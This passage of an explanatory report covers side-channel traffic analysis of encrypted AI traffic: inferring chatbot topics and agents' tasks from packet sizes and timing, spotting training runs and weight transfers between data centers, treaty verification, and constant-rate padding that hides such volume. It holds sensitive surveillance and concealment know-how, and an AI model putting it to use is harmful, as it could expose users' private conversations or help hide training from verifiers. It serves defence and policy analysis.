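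For 17 of the 28 models, the classifier could catch a fifth of the money-laundering conversations without a false alarm in the test, and for eight of those 17 it could catch half. Packet sizes alone were enough for most models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens per message, was much harder to attack. But grouping tokens does not explain all the differences, because Amazon's Nova Pro sent them one at a time and was even harder to attack, while Alibaba's Qwen models grouped about four and were still vulnerable.

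*Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account, describes an eavesdropper monitoring 10,000 conversations, one of which is on a target topic. It says that for many models, nearly every conversation the eavesdropper flagged would be on that topic, but notes that this is a projection from limited test data. With only one on-topic conversation to find, a single false alarm would mean that at least half of the flagged conversations were off-topic.

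### One conversation in 10,000

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, are on the watched topic. A classifier that detects 20 per cent of those raises 20 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,900 conversations, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct.

In general, if p is the share of conversations on the topic, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

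share of alarms that are right = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p)).

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Correct alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 20 | 95% |

Where McDonald and Bar Or report 100 per cent precision, they assume a false-alarm rate of zero. Their published figures imply that each test contained about 2,340 background conversations. In a test of that size, a single false alarm cuts the projected precision at 50 per cent detection from 100 to 10.5 per cent, the figure they give for four models.

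Zero false alarms in 2,340 conversations is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1 in 800, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The test therefore cannot distinguish the top row of the table from the bottom one. The researchers would have needed about 150,000 background conversations without a false alarm to show that at least half the alarms would be right. The background conversations were also easy to distinguish from the target subject, because few random Quora questions are about neighbouring subjects, such as tax fraud or banking rules, that might produce similar answers.

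A classifier whose alarms are wrong 98 per cent of the time can still be useful to a state, because one in 50 flagged conversations is on the watched topic, compared with one in 10,000 overall. Monitoring more than one conversation per user helps even more. For example, a million users might each have two conversations, with 100 users discussing the watched topic both times. A classifier that detects 20 per cent of conversations on the topic and falsely flags 1 in 1,000 others would flag both conversations for about four of those 100 users and about one of the rest. About four in five users flagged twice would therefore have discussed the topic.

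This works only if the errors are independent, and they may not be. For example, a bank's compliance officer could trigger false alarms every day. A state can correct such mistakes if it treats an alarm as a reason to look more closely. If it treats the alarm as proof, it will punish people for questions they never asked.

### What padding fixes

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. All the recordings in the study date from before the fixes.

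OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral chose random padding, as Cloudflare had in March 2024. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, where 100 means catching every target with no false alarms. Microsoft considers the remaining risk to its own product impractical, but the score alone does not establish that. In the main experiment, the classifier had a similar score of 93.4 on the same model without padding, and it could still catch 5 per cent of the target conversations before its first false alarm. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different recordings.

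Providers can also send tokens in larger groups or insert fake packets. Groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, though not for GPT-4o mini. Grouping also makes text appear less smoothly on screen. Fake packets double or triple the traffic. Sending data at a constant rate would hide more than any of these methods, but with more overhead.

Padding protects only the connection on which the provider applies it. If a clinic builds its own chatbot on a large company's model, the clinic's server receives the padded answer, decrypts it and streams it to the patient over a second connection, often one token at a time and without padding. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. They picked the correct medical topic from ten options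 92 per cent of the time on a GPT-based chatbot they had built with a popular web framework.

The researchers also built a system that reconstructs both sides of a conversation, and report that it recovers about 70 per cent of the information on average. It finds similar conversations in a collection the attacker made beforehand, then uses a language model to write text that fits the recorded pattern. But the medical questions followed a fixed form, asking which disease on a given list best matched the symptoms. Free conversation gives the attacker far more possibilities to choose between.

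OpenAI turns this protective padding on by default, but developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network links, according to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page of its programming documentation. A leased private line does not justify that trust, as MUSCULAR showed.

### Recognising agents, models and tasks

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to search the web, run code or make images. Each tool leaves its own pattern in the encrypted traffic. When an agent creates an image, it sends a short description, pauses, then sends a large burst of data.

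*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system for recognising these patterns. The researchers wrote prompts that made each agent do its main job, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained a classifier on the number of packets and bytes in each short interval. The classifier identified the type of activity correctly 94 per cent of the time. It scored 0.87 at telling 50 agents apart, on a scale where 1 means no missed agents and no false matches. It still scored above 0.80 when the test included agents that were not in its training data.

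The team then tried to infer users' occupations from the agents they used. It sorted occupations into 12 groups and had the system pick three for each user. The right group was among the three 74 per cent of the time for simulated users in jobs where AI is most useful, 59 per cent for simulated users across all 923 occupations in the database, and 69 per cent for 49 real participants. Three random guesses would include the right group about 25 per cent of the time if the groups were equally common.

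The base-rate problem also applies here. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2024 count of 755,297 custom agents on OpenAI's platform alone, whereas AgentPrint monitored 50. They also assumed that a user talks to one agent at a time and that the eavesdropper can separate this traffic from other browsing.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested several kinds of inference under the same conditions. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions. They also recorded teams of two to five agents doing ten kinds of task, such as fixing software, analysing contracts and answering medical questions. They report 2,838 team runs in their summary but 3,970 in their description of the method.

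| What the classifier had to identify | Correct | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models wrote the answer | 96% | 10% |
| Which of six kinds of prompt the user sent, from the answer alone | 67% | 17% |
| Which of ten tasks a team of agents was doing | 85–86% | 10% |

These figures come from the detailed results, and the summary gives somewhat higher ones. The strongest clue to the model was the pattern of bursts, which are runs of packets in the same direction. The classifier easily told apart two models built on the same base, so it was recognising the whole system and its writing habits, not just the model's design. The length of the encrypted question alone identified the kind of prompt 52 per cent of the time, and padding the answers would not hide that length.

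An eavesdropper who saw the traffic of only one agent in a team could still identify the task 67 to 78 per cent of the time. However, accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent when a classifier trained on teams with a central coordinator was tested on teams without one, or vice versa. An eavesdropper would therefore need to know roughly how a company organises its agents.

Pouryousef and colleagues tested defences that are easy to apply. Rewording the prompts cut recognition of the models from 93 to 70 per cent, and changing how randomly the models pick words cut it to between 75 and 89 per cent. The team did not test padding or sending tokens in larger groups, the defences that commercial providers use. All the models were small, and the team ran them on its own server with no other users on the connection.

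### What a carrier sees outside the laboratory

None of these teams recorded traffic at a carrier. In the Whisper Leak experiment, the researchers recorded each answer alone and complete on a machine they controlled. A carrier has to pick out the same answer from all its customers' other traffic.

A carrier can fairly easily pick out chatbot traffic on the line from a user's home. The browser or app opens its own connection to the service, which the carrier can follow by its addresses and port numbers. The carrier also knows who pays for the line. The server name, which TLS usually leaves visible, often identifies the service. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved AI tools in companies, describes exceptions in which connections pass through delivery networks that unrelated services share, or through relays with innocuous names. A model on the user's own computer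 produces no traffic for the carrier to see.

Microsoft advises worried users to add a VPN. The VPN hides which service they are using, but if the chatbot is the only program sending data, the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets still vary with its answer. Streaming a video at the same time would make that pattern harder to detect.

A tap at the border or the landing station records different traffic depending on where the user's connection ends. If the provider has no server in the user's country, each user's stream crosses the cable separately, and the tap records the same traffic pattern as one on the user's home line. If the provider has a front-end server in the country, the user's connection ends there, and the answers reach that server over the company's own link, mixed with those for other users.

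If 10,000 people are each receiving answers at 50 tokens a second, with one token per message, the link between the data centers carries 500,000 small messages a second, or one every two microseconds on average. If the company encrypts the whole link, someone tapping it cannot read the addresses and port numbers that would sort the packets into conversations. None of the experiments tried to isolate a single conversation from such a mixture. If only one user were active, the link would be no better protected than that user's own connection.

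Results that depend on message size should apply best to a national carrier that can watch individual connections. Routers do not change the length of a TLS message, so a tap that misses no packets can measure it as well at an exchange as on the user's machine. The attacks by Weiss and colleagues and by McDonald and Bar Or relied mainly on sizes, and both used traffic captured from commercial services over the internet. A carrier should be able to repeat them wherever services still send answers without padding. The attacks need only the answers, so the carrier does not have to see both directions of a connection, which may take different cables.

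Timing is less certain, because busy routers delay some packets more than others. In the 2026 benchmark, the typical gap between packets of an answer was 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model. Delays on a good line usually vary by less than that, but none of the researchers measured the effect on a long international route. The tests on teams of agents least resemble a carrier's conditions, because the researchers recorded that traffic on an internal interface of their own server. AgentPrint used real commercial agents, but it assumes that the eavesdropper can isolate one agent's traffic, which would often be impossible on a household line.

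In November 2025, iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used Whisper Leak outside the laboratory. This is weak reassurance, because a provider cannot detect a passive tap.

Padding also does not protect conversations that an agency recorded before it was introduced. If the agency kept the size and time of every packet, it could run a classifier on them years later. It would also need sample conversations with the same models from the same period, which it could have made as a paying customer. At eight bytes per packet, a million answers of 500 packets each would take 4 gigabytes, so storage would not be an obstacle. If Swiss law treats packet sizes as metadata, the army could keep them for five years. An agency that kept only the total size and duration of each connection, as many network logs do, could not run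 these attacks. The published documents on Tempora and the Swiss programme do not show which kind of record the agencies keep.

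## What traffic volume reveals about training runs and weight transfers

A training run that spans two data centers can send terabytes between them many times a day, which is far easier to notice than one person's conversation with a chatbot. The host state could detect large, regular transfers between two sites with a tap that records only the size and timing of traffic. Identifying the transfers as a training run or estimating the model's size from these records would be harder, and nobody appears to have publicly tested whether either can be done on such a line.

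### Why a run at one site sends little outside

In each training step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model and compute a gradient, which has one number for each parameter (weight) and shows how to adjust it. Thousands of chips can divide this work in several ways. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on different examples, and the groups average their gradients at the end of the step. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds only some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the group with the next layers. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer.

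*CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) explains that tensor parallelism makes chips exchange data at every layer, which is too often for a long-distance link. It describes data and pipeline parallelism as the main candidates for links between data centers.

If the whole training run fits on one site, the data its chips exchange never leaves that site. The outside line carries the training data in, and later carries out logs, occasional backups and the finished model. A training set of 15 trillion text tokens, at about four bytes each, is 60 terabytes. A line running at 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) delivers that in 80 minutes, perhaps weeks before the run begins. The host state might then see very little traffic for three months while the chips work at full power.

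In November 2025, Microsoft's *Infinite scale* announced a dedicated long-distance network for AI because training jobs with trillions of parameters were outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. The network connects the company's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

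### A trillion parameters at two sites

The size of a gradient is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each, a rule that Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Life of a Token*. A model with a trillion parameters and two-byte gradients therefore produces 2 terabytes per step. With plain data parallelism, the sites exchange gradients once per batch, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* explains. Each of two sites needs the other's gradients, so 2 terabytes cross the line in each direction. If a step takes 20 seconds, the average rate each way is

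2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 20 seconds = 800 Gb/s.

The bursts would be faster than this average. If the chips compute for 16 seconds and exchange gradients in the remaining four, the line has to carry 4,000 Gb/s during those four seconds. Twenty seconds is also long for a training step. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts typical steps at a few seconds, and a five-second step would raise the average to 3,200 Gb/s.

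Chen and colleagues' figures for real links show where this is feasible. Dedicated equipment can carry 200 Gb/s per port between campuses up to about 40 kilometers apart, and a company could combine many ports for more capacity. Ordinary connections between cloud regions carry 1.4 to 5 Gb/s, so a 2-terabyte exchange would take almost an hour on even the fastest.

Companies can reduce the traffic by synchronising less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, H, and then sends the difference between its weights at the start and end of that period. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*:

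Δ = θ(t − H) − θ(t),

where θ(t) is the site's set of weights at step t. The difference has one number per parameter however large H is, so each exchange is still 2 terabytes. With H at 100 and 20-second steps, an exchange takes place every 2,000 seconds and the average falls to 8 Gb/s.

On an otherwise idle 100-gigabit line, this schedule would be easy to notice. The line would be full for 160 seconds, then quiet for about half an hour, 43 times a day. Over 54 days, the time Meta needed to train Llama 3 405B, an observer could record more than 2,300 bursts.

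In a newer form of the method, the sites divide the weights into fragments and synchronise a different one at each step while the chips keep computing. Douillard, Rush and colleagues used 24 fragments. With 100 fragments, sites training the trillion-parameter model would send 20 gigabytes per step. The average would still be 8 Gb/s, but the half-hourly bursts would disappear. A weaker 20-second rhythm might remain if the sites sent each fragment as fast as the line allowed.

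| How two sites synchronise a trillion parameters | Each exchange, each way | Interval | Average, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients every step | 2 TB | 20 seconds | 800 Gb/s |
| All changes every 100 steps | 2 TB | 33 minutes | 8 Gb/s |
| One of 100 fragments every step | 20 GB | 20 seconds | 8 Gb/s |
| One bit per parameter every 100 steps | 125 GB | 33 minutes | 0.5 Gb/s |

The last row uses an idea from *GeoMesh* (2026), a system that sends mostly just the sign of each number in the update. GeoMesh also sends a little information about the size of the changes, which the table leaves out.

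### What companies and researchers have run

Published results support the general scale of these savings. For training across eight data centers, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares 198 Gb/s for conventional data parallelism with 0.84 Gb/s for the new method, about a 236-fold reduction. Both figures come from simulation and describe the line capacity required. That capacity can fall by a larger factor than the number of bytes sent, because the sites no longer have to fit each exchange into a short pause.

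Google has also done this on real lines, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s. At two bytes per parameter, a full update to that model is 24 gigabytes and would take 38 to 96 seconds to send. A trillion-parameter model is 83 times larger, so each full update would take 53 minutes to 2.2 hours over the same connections. Training it this way would require faster lines, smaller updates or longer gaps between updates.

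Other open accounts cover models of similar or moderately larger size. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) mentions INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained across three continents, and Google's 2023 disclosure that it had trained Gemini at more than one data center. Douillard, Rush and colleagues cite a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by participants who did not have to trust one another. The largest companies disclose the least about their traffic. Microsoft's announcement describes jobs with trillions of parameters and more than 120,000 miles of new fiber, but does not give the capacity of the line between its sites or a synchronization schedule. The figures for a trillion parameters are therefore calculations, and no company has published measurements to compare them with.

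Microsoft's AI network carries no general cloud traffic, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. This would make bursts easier for an observer to see than on a line shared with other customers' backups and video calls. However, Microsoft also uses the network for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and making synthetic data, so a large burst need not come from training a new model from scratch.

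### Estimating a model's size from a burst

An observer who records a 2-terabyte burst can estimate the size of the model by dividing the burst by the number of bytes per parameter, but has to guess that number. The model would have 500 billion parameters at four bytes each, 1 trillion at two bytes, 2 trillion at one byte, or 16 trillion at one bit.

*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes a small run across university sites and rented servers that reduced each number from four bytes to one and synchronised every 20 minutes. It also covers fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A company that used LoRA on a trillion-parameter model could send updates thousands of times smaller than the model. The paper also considers representing an update as a random seed and a single number, which would take only a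 few bytes for a model of any size.

When training uses pipeline parallelism, the traffic between sites consists of activations, so its volume depends on the width of the layers and the amount of text in the batch, not on the parameter count. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that if 128 copies of each model process one training sequence apiece, the boundary between two sites carries about 17 billion numbers for Llama 3 405B and fewer than 4 billion for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters (685 billion against 406 billion), but Llama has wider layers and its training sequences were twice as long.

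Equipment along the route could also change the volume. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* proposes programmable chips in the network that copy updates to several sites and add up the ones coming back, so a tap beyond such a device would record one combined update instead of several. Putting the device in a carrier's building would also weaken security. It would normally have to read the updates to add them, so the sites could not encrypt them end to end in the usual way.

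Changes over time may be more informative than any single burst. If one company's bursts triple in size between two runs while their timing and general shape stay the same, an observer could reasonably guess that the model is larger. But a switch from one-byte to four-byte updates would have a similar effect, and the observer could not directly rule that out.

### Copying weights and checkpoints

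After training a model, a company sends the weights to the data centers that will serve it. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is 1 terabyte and takes 80 seconds to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second line. If the line runs at an average of 30 per cent of capacity, the transfer is about 0.3 per cent of a day's traffic.

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of everything needed to resume the run. The common optimiser Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, so a checkpoint that stores the parameter and both averages at four bytes each takes up 12 bytes per parameter.

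| What the company sends, for a trillion parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size | Time at 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in a compact format | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 40 seconds |
| Weights at one byte | 1 | 1 TB | 80 seconds |
| Weights at two bytes | 2 | 2 TB | 160 seconds |
| Full checkpoint | 12 | 12 TB | 16 minutes |

Many checkpoints never leave the site. A checkpoint might cross the border if the company keeps backups in another country, or after a breakdown. In the system that Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe, a site that has been offline for a long time gets the current state of the run from another site before rejoining.

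The clearest sign of a release would be one origin sending files of the same size to many data centers within a few hours. A host state usually sees only the copy that enters its territory, although a country that many cables pass through could see several. A state could also compare new transfers with past ones. If a transfer of about a terabyte reached the local data center a few days before each of a company's last four releases, a fifth such transfer would be a useful warning of another release.

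Identifying an open-weight model takes much less guesswork than identifying an unreleased one, because anyone can look up its file sizes. TLS does not hide sizes, so an observer who sees a data center download 163 files could compare them with a public list and probably identify the model. This works only if the observer can separate the files. A company can remove most of the identifying information by sending the files through a busy IPsec tunnel or combining them into one archive first. There appears to be no published test of this method on model weights.

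### What else looks like training or a release

The NSA could not tell why Yahoo was moving mail archives between its data centers, even though the MUSCULAR program let the agency read the archives. An observer of encrypted traffic can see only its size, direction and schedule.

| Pattern on the line | A possible reading | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal bursts both ways every few minutes | Two sites averaging gradients or weight changes | Databases that copy changes in both directions |
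| Steady, equal traffic both ways, day and night | Training that sends fragments, or a pipeline split between sites | Continuous storage replication |
| About a terabyte from one site to many | A new model | A dataset or a large software update |
| The same one-way transfer every hour | Reinforcement learning, with new weights going to sites that generate answers | Scheduled backups |
| One very large transfer to a single site | A checkpoint | Training data or an archive |

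Chatbot traffic can reach similar totals. A service that sends every token separately adds about 200 bytes of overhead to each one, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). An average of 8 Gb/s could therefore come from about 100,000 people receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second. But chatbot traffic would mostly flow out of the data center and fall at night, while gradients flow equally in both directions at all hours.

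However, the daily cycle is not a reliable test. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a training run that added sites whenever spare chips became available, growing from four sites to as many as 16 and then shrinking again. A company that trained on chips its customers left idle at night would also produce traffic with a daily cycle.

The pattern is also harder to recognize on real networks. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* reports that congestion and route changes made delays between its sites vary considerably over time. In the Decoupled DiLoCo system, sites do not wait for the slowest one, so a site with older chips can fall out of step or miss an exchange. If a company splits the traffic among four cables, a tap on one records perhaps a quarter of each burst, and an observer who mistook that for the whole would estimate the model at a quarter of its true size.

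None of these patterns is visible if the company uses optical encryption that keeps the signal constant.

### Recognising training from inside the data center

The evidence that training traffic has a recognisable pattern is good, but it comes from inside data centers. Ye and colleagues show that the model and the way engineers divide it determine the size, order and destination of every exchange. In their profile of a 7-billion-parameter model, pipeline traffic appears as flat blocks, while gradient traffic rises and falls in steps as different layers finish. *HyGra* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle in which traffic builds up as the pipeline fills, stays level, then drops to zero. Both teams were designing or simulating networks for operators, and neither tried to identify an unknown workload.

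*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) identified jobs from network records alone. The records came from a company that rents out thousands of chips and does not know what its customers are training. The company's switches recorded the source, destination, start time, duration and size of each flow, and the study did not use the contents.

The software first puts any two chips that communicate into the same group, since chips in different jobs have no reason to exchange data. It then uses a map of the building to merge groups that occupy the same servers, because traffic inside a server never reaches a switch. Next, it uses the flow sizes between each pair of chips to distinguish pipeline exchanges, which all have the same size within a training step, from gradient exchanges, which have several sizes. Finally, it finds the boundaries between training steps by looking for sudden changes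 in the gaps between gradient flows.

The system used one minute of records to find 19 training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 chips, and the engineers confirmed the result with the customers. It also correctly classified every pair of communicating chips in five jobs of 1,024 chips each, for which the team knew the correct answers. In a separate test, it reconstructed the timing of one job to within 0.3 per cent of the job's own logs.

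A tapper on an encrypted line between sites has much less information. The first three steps require individual chip addresses, a server map or the sizes of separate flows. Link encryption hides the addresses and mixes the flows into one stream, and most of a job's traffic never reaches the line. The fourth step needs only timing, so an outsider could imitate it most easily. It might recover the interval between synchronisations if one job dominates the line, but with 19 jobs sharing the line, the changes that mark one job's steps would be hard to separate from those of the others.

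### The nearest tests from outside

No published study appears to have identified a training run, or estimated a model's size, by observing only the encrypted traffic between data centers. The closest experiments concern federated learning, in which phones or laptops train copies of a small model and send updates to a central server. The traffic resembles that of a training run split between sites, but on a much smaller scale. Each device receives a model, stops transmitting while it trains, and then sends back an update.

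In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted Wi-Fi traffic from a small Nvidia computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook. They used it to try to tell whether each device was training a convolutional network (mostly for images) or a recurrent network (for sequences). Using four or five minutes of traffic at a time, their classifier scored above 98 per cent when every recording came from one of these two model families, and up to 91 per cent when the test also included other traffic.

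*FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026), by two of the same researchers and a colleague, tests the idea on a 5G network, where an eavesdropper cannot see individual packets but can read the base station's unencrypted transmission schedule. It adds transformers, the family that includes chatbots, and its classifier scored 0.93 out of 1 at telling the three families apart. When models had similar numbers of parameters, the classifier needed the timing of the traffic as well as its volume, partly because the length of the silence reflects how much computation the model requires.

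These results make it plausible that size and timing would reveal something about larger runs, but they do not show how well the method would work. The Wi-Fi experiment assumed that each device trained one model at a time and kept a fixed hardware address, so the eavesdropper could easily isolate its traffic. Both experiments also had training examples from the same setup they were tested on. A host state has no labelled recordings of trillion-parameter runs to learn from, unless an operator provides some or the state has runs of its own. Telling a transformer from an image model would also be of little use against a company already known to train transformers.

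### Why treaty inspectors want the operator's help

Researchers designing verification for future AI treaties have studied how one country could tell whether another was secretly training a large model. Some of their proposals use network taps, but none relies on an outsider interpreting ciphertext.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device on the line between a data center and the outside world. Because the traffic arrives encrypted, the device usually sits behind the machine that decrypts it. It computes hashes, which are short fingerprints, of all data entering or leaving, and gives the inspector only the hashes. The operator must store the original data and, when the inspector picks a hash, send the matching data to a secure facility. A computer there can rerun the declared work and check that it produces the same result.

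An inspector does not have to check everything. If the operator has misreported a fraction p of its records and the inspector checks k at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 0.1 per cent and 3,200 checks, this is 96 per cent. If the data center also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes ciphertext, and the operator has to keep the session keys so the facility can decrypt the ciphertext later.

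Other proposals need even more access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests taps between the chips themselves, using devices both countries have examined. It lists signals intelligence among the methods a country might use without the other's consent, but calls the effectiveness of national intelligence work "unclear".

These designs suggest that encrypted traffic alone cannot prove what a data center computed, but they are weaker evidence about what a host state could guess from it. A treaty inspector has to convince other governments and catch an operator who is trying to cheat, while keeping the operator's models confidential. A spy agency can act on a guess that is right two times out of three, and has no duty to protect the operator's secrets. The operator may also not be trying to disguise its traffic.

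*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting traffic volume. A group of, say, 128 chips could communicate freely with one another, but inspectors would restrict the group's outside connection so that it could send text to users but not exchange gradients with other chips. The inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the restriction.

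The same reasoning can help a passive observer rule things out. If a host state can see every line out of a data center and the lines carry no more than 10 Gb/s in total, the site is not exchanging a trillion two-byte gradients at every step. But it could still be exchanging them every 100 steps, or running the whole job by itself. Scher and Thiergart count progress in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification, and methods published since their report have made low traffic even weaker evidence that a site is not part of a distributed training run.

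### Power, chips and other signs

A host state has other ways to learn about a data center without decrypting anything. The electricity company knows how much power the site uses. Microsoft says that each of its Fairwater racks draws about 140 kilowatts and holds up to 72 chips. A reading of 100 megawatts would correspond to about 51,000 chips at full power, or somewhat fewer after allowing for cooling. Customs records and export licences may give the number of chips more directly.

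Multiplying the number of chips by the length of a run gives a rough measure of its scale. Jiang and colleagues cite 16,384 chips and 54 days for Llama 3 405B, which is 21 million chip-hours. A government that knew how many chips a site had, and saw its power use rise in March and fall in May, could make this estimate without tapping its traffic. The method also works for a run at a single site, where outside traffic reveals almost nothing.

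It is hard to tell from power use what the chips are doing. Large training jobs make power use swing, because thousands of chips start and stop together, and a fast enough meter could record the pattern. But these swings can destabilise the grid, so Microsoft reduces them with software that adds work during lulls, power thresholds that the chips enforce, and on-site energy storage. These measures would also make the pattern harder to detect from the meter. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying work by power use is "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state that wants to hide the work. They expect it to be easier with temporary access to the code, which would provide correctly labelled examples.

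Combining traffic volume with power use might work better than either alone. If a data center's power use dips each time a burst of traffic crosses the line, the burst is more likely to come from a training run than a backup. This inference would fail if the company smoothed its power use or sent its updates in fragments while the chips kept working.

Staff interviews and whistleblower reports are another source. Baker and colleagues include both among their methods, with satellite images and public information as supplements. A host state can question employees and contractors on its territory, and companies often announce their largest sites.

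Unlike a meter, a tap can show which sites work together. Even when encryption hides the internet addresses, the carrier's records usually show where a leased line ends. If a data center in the host state begins exchanging equal volumes of traffic with two foreign sites in the same week, and continues for two months, the government has reason to suspect a joint training run that uses chips beyond those on its own territory.

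## Hiding volume by sending at a constant rate

Training runs and weight transfers cause bursts of traffic, which a company can hide by sending packets of one size at a constant rate all day. When it has no data to send, it fills the packets with meaningless bytes. Encryption makes these dummy packets look the same as real ones, so a tap records the same stream whether or not a training run is under way. Hiding the size and frequency of traffic this way is called traffic-flow confidentiality. Only constant sending completely defeats volume analysis, because anything less leaves some difference between a busy link and a quiet one.

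### Padding and dummy packets in IPsec

Kent's IPsec standard has included the basic tools since 2005. Before encrypting a packet, the sending gateway can add padding so that every packet is the same size. The receiving gateway finds the true length in the original packet's header and removes the padding. The sending gateway can also create dummy packets. It marks each one with the number 59 in an encrypted field that normally gives the type of contents, and the receiving gateway discards any packet with that number.

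Kent calls a constant rate "the most secure approach" but considers it impractical in many settings, because each tunnel needs its own stream. Suppose a company has ten data centers, each with a line of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) and a tunnel to each of the other nine. Each tunnel would get a fixed 44 Gb/s, and a busy tunnel could not use an idle tunnel's capacity.

This method also wastes space, because each IPsec packet carries data from only one original packet. If the outgoing packets are 1,500 bytes long, a 40-byte acknowledgement needs 1,406 bytes of padding. A 1,500-byte original doesn't fit in one packet once the gateway has added its headers, so it takes two, and more than half of the link's capacity is lost.

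### Packing and splitting with IP-TFS

*RFC 9347* (Hopps) describes IP-TFS, a newer IPsec mode that removes most of this waste. The administrator chooses a packet size and a total bandwidth, which together determine how many packets the gateway sends per second. A 400 Gb/s link carries about 32 million 1,500-byte packets per second, or one every 31 nanoseconds. The gateway treats the waiting data as one continuous stream and cuts it to fit the packets.

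In Hopps's example, packets of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes are waiting, and each outgoing packet has room for 1,400 bytes of data:

- The first carries the whole of the first 750-byte packet and 650 bytes of the second.
- The second carries the other 100 bytes, both small packets and the first 1,000 bytes of the large one.
- The third carries the next 1,400 bytes of the large packet.
- The fourth carries its last 600 bytes and 800 bytes of padding.

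A number near the start of each outgoing packet shows where the next original packet begins, so the receiver can resume there if an earlier outgoing packet is lost. The overhead is about 4 per cent at this packet size, however small the original packets are. After Ethernet's own overhead, about 94 per cent of the link is available for data. With the older padding method, 2.6 per cent would have been available on a link full of 40-byte packets.

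IP-TFS can run at a fixed rate only where the company has full administrative control of the path, since a stream that never slows down could crowd out other people's traffic. On shared networks, the gateway has to lower its rate when packets are lost and raise it once the losses stop. Someone tapping the line can see these changes. They are harmless if other customers cause the congestion, but they reveal the company's own bursts if those bursts cause it.

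The packet format also works without a constant rate, but Hopps makes no promise about what it hides in that case. *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, from the documentation of the open-source IPsec program strongSwan, likewise describes constant-rate sending as an addition to packing and splitting. An administrator who turns on packing and splitting therefore has to check that constant-rate sending is running too.

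### Constant frames and constant light

The equivalent for MACsec is an optional addition, IEEE's *802.1AEdk* (2023). It describes how a device can put several Ethernet frames, plus padding, inside one encrypted frame. This hides the original frames' sizes and the hardware addresses of the machines that sent them.

*MAC Privacy Protection Overview* (Fedyk and Seaman, 2022) explains the two ways of sending that a device following the amendment must support. A "privacy frame" hides the original addresses and can round up the length, but it is sent when there is data to send. Only a "privacy channel", which sends fixed-size frames at regular intervals, hides volume. The administrator assigns traffic to either method or to neither according to its priority, so a company that protected its phone calls but left bulk copying in the ordinary class would expose the transfers it most wanted to hide.

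Optical encryption needs no dummy packets because the signal already runs constantly. Kent compares a constant stream of IPsec packets to this kind of link encryption.

Constant-rate sending hides volume only until the padding is removed, so the stream's endpoint matters as much as the encryption's. If a MACsec privacy channel or an encrypted wavelength ends at a carrier's router, the carrier removes the padding and sees the real traffic. An IP-TFS stream stays constant through every carrier building between the company's two gateways.

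### What the empty capacity costs

A 400 Gb/s link that is 40 per cent full on average carries 160 Gb/s of data. Constant sending fills the whole link, two and a half times what the data needs. In general, if u is the average share of the link in use, the multiple is

1 / u.

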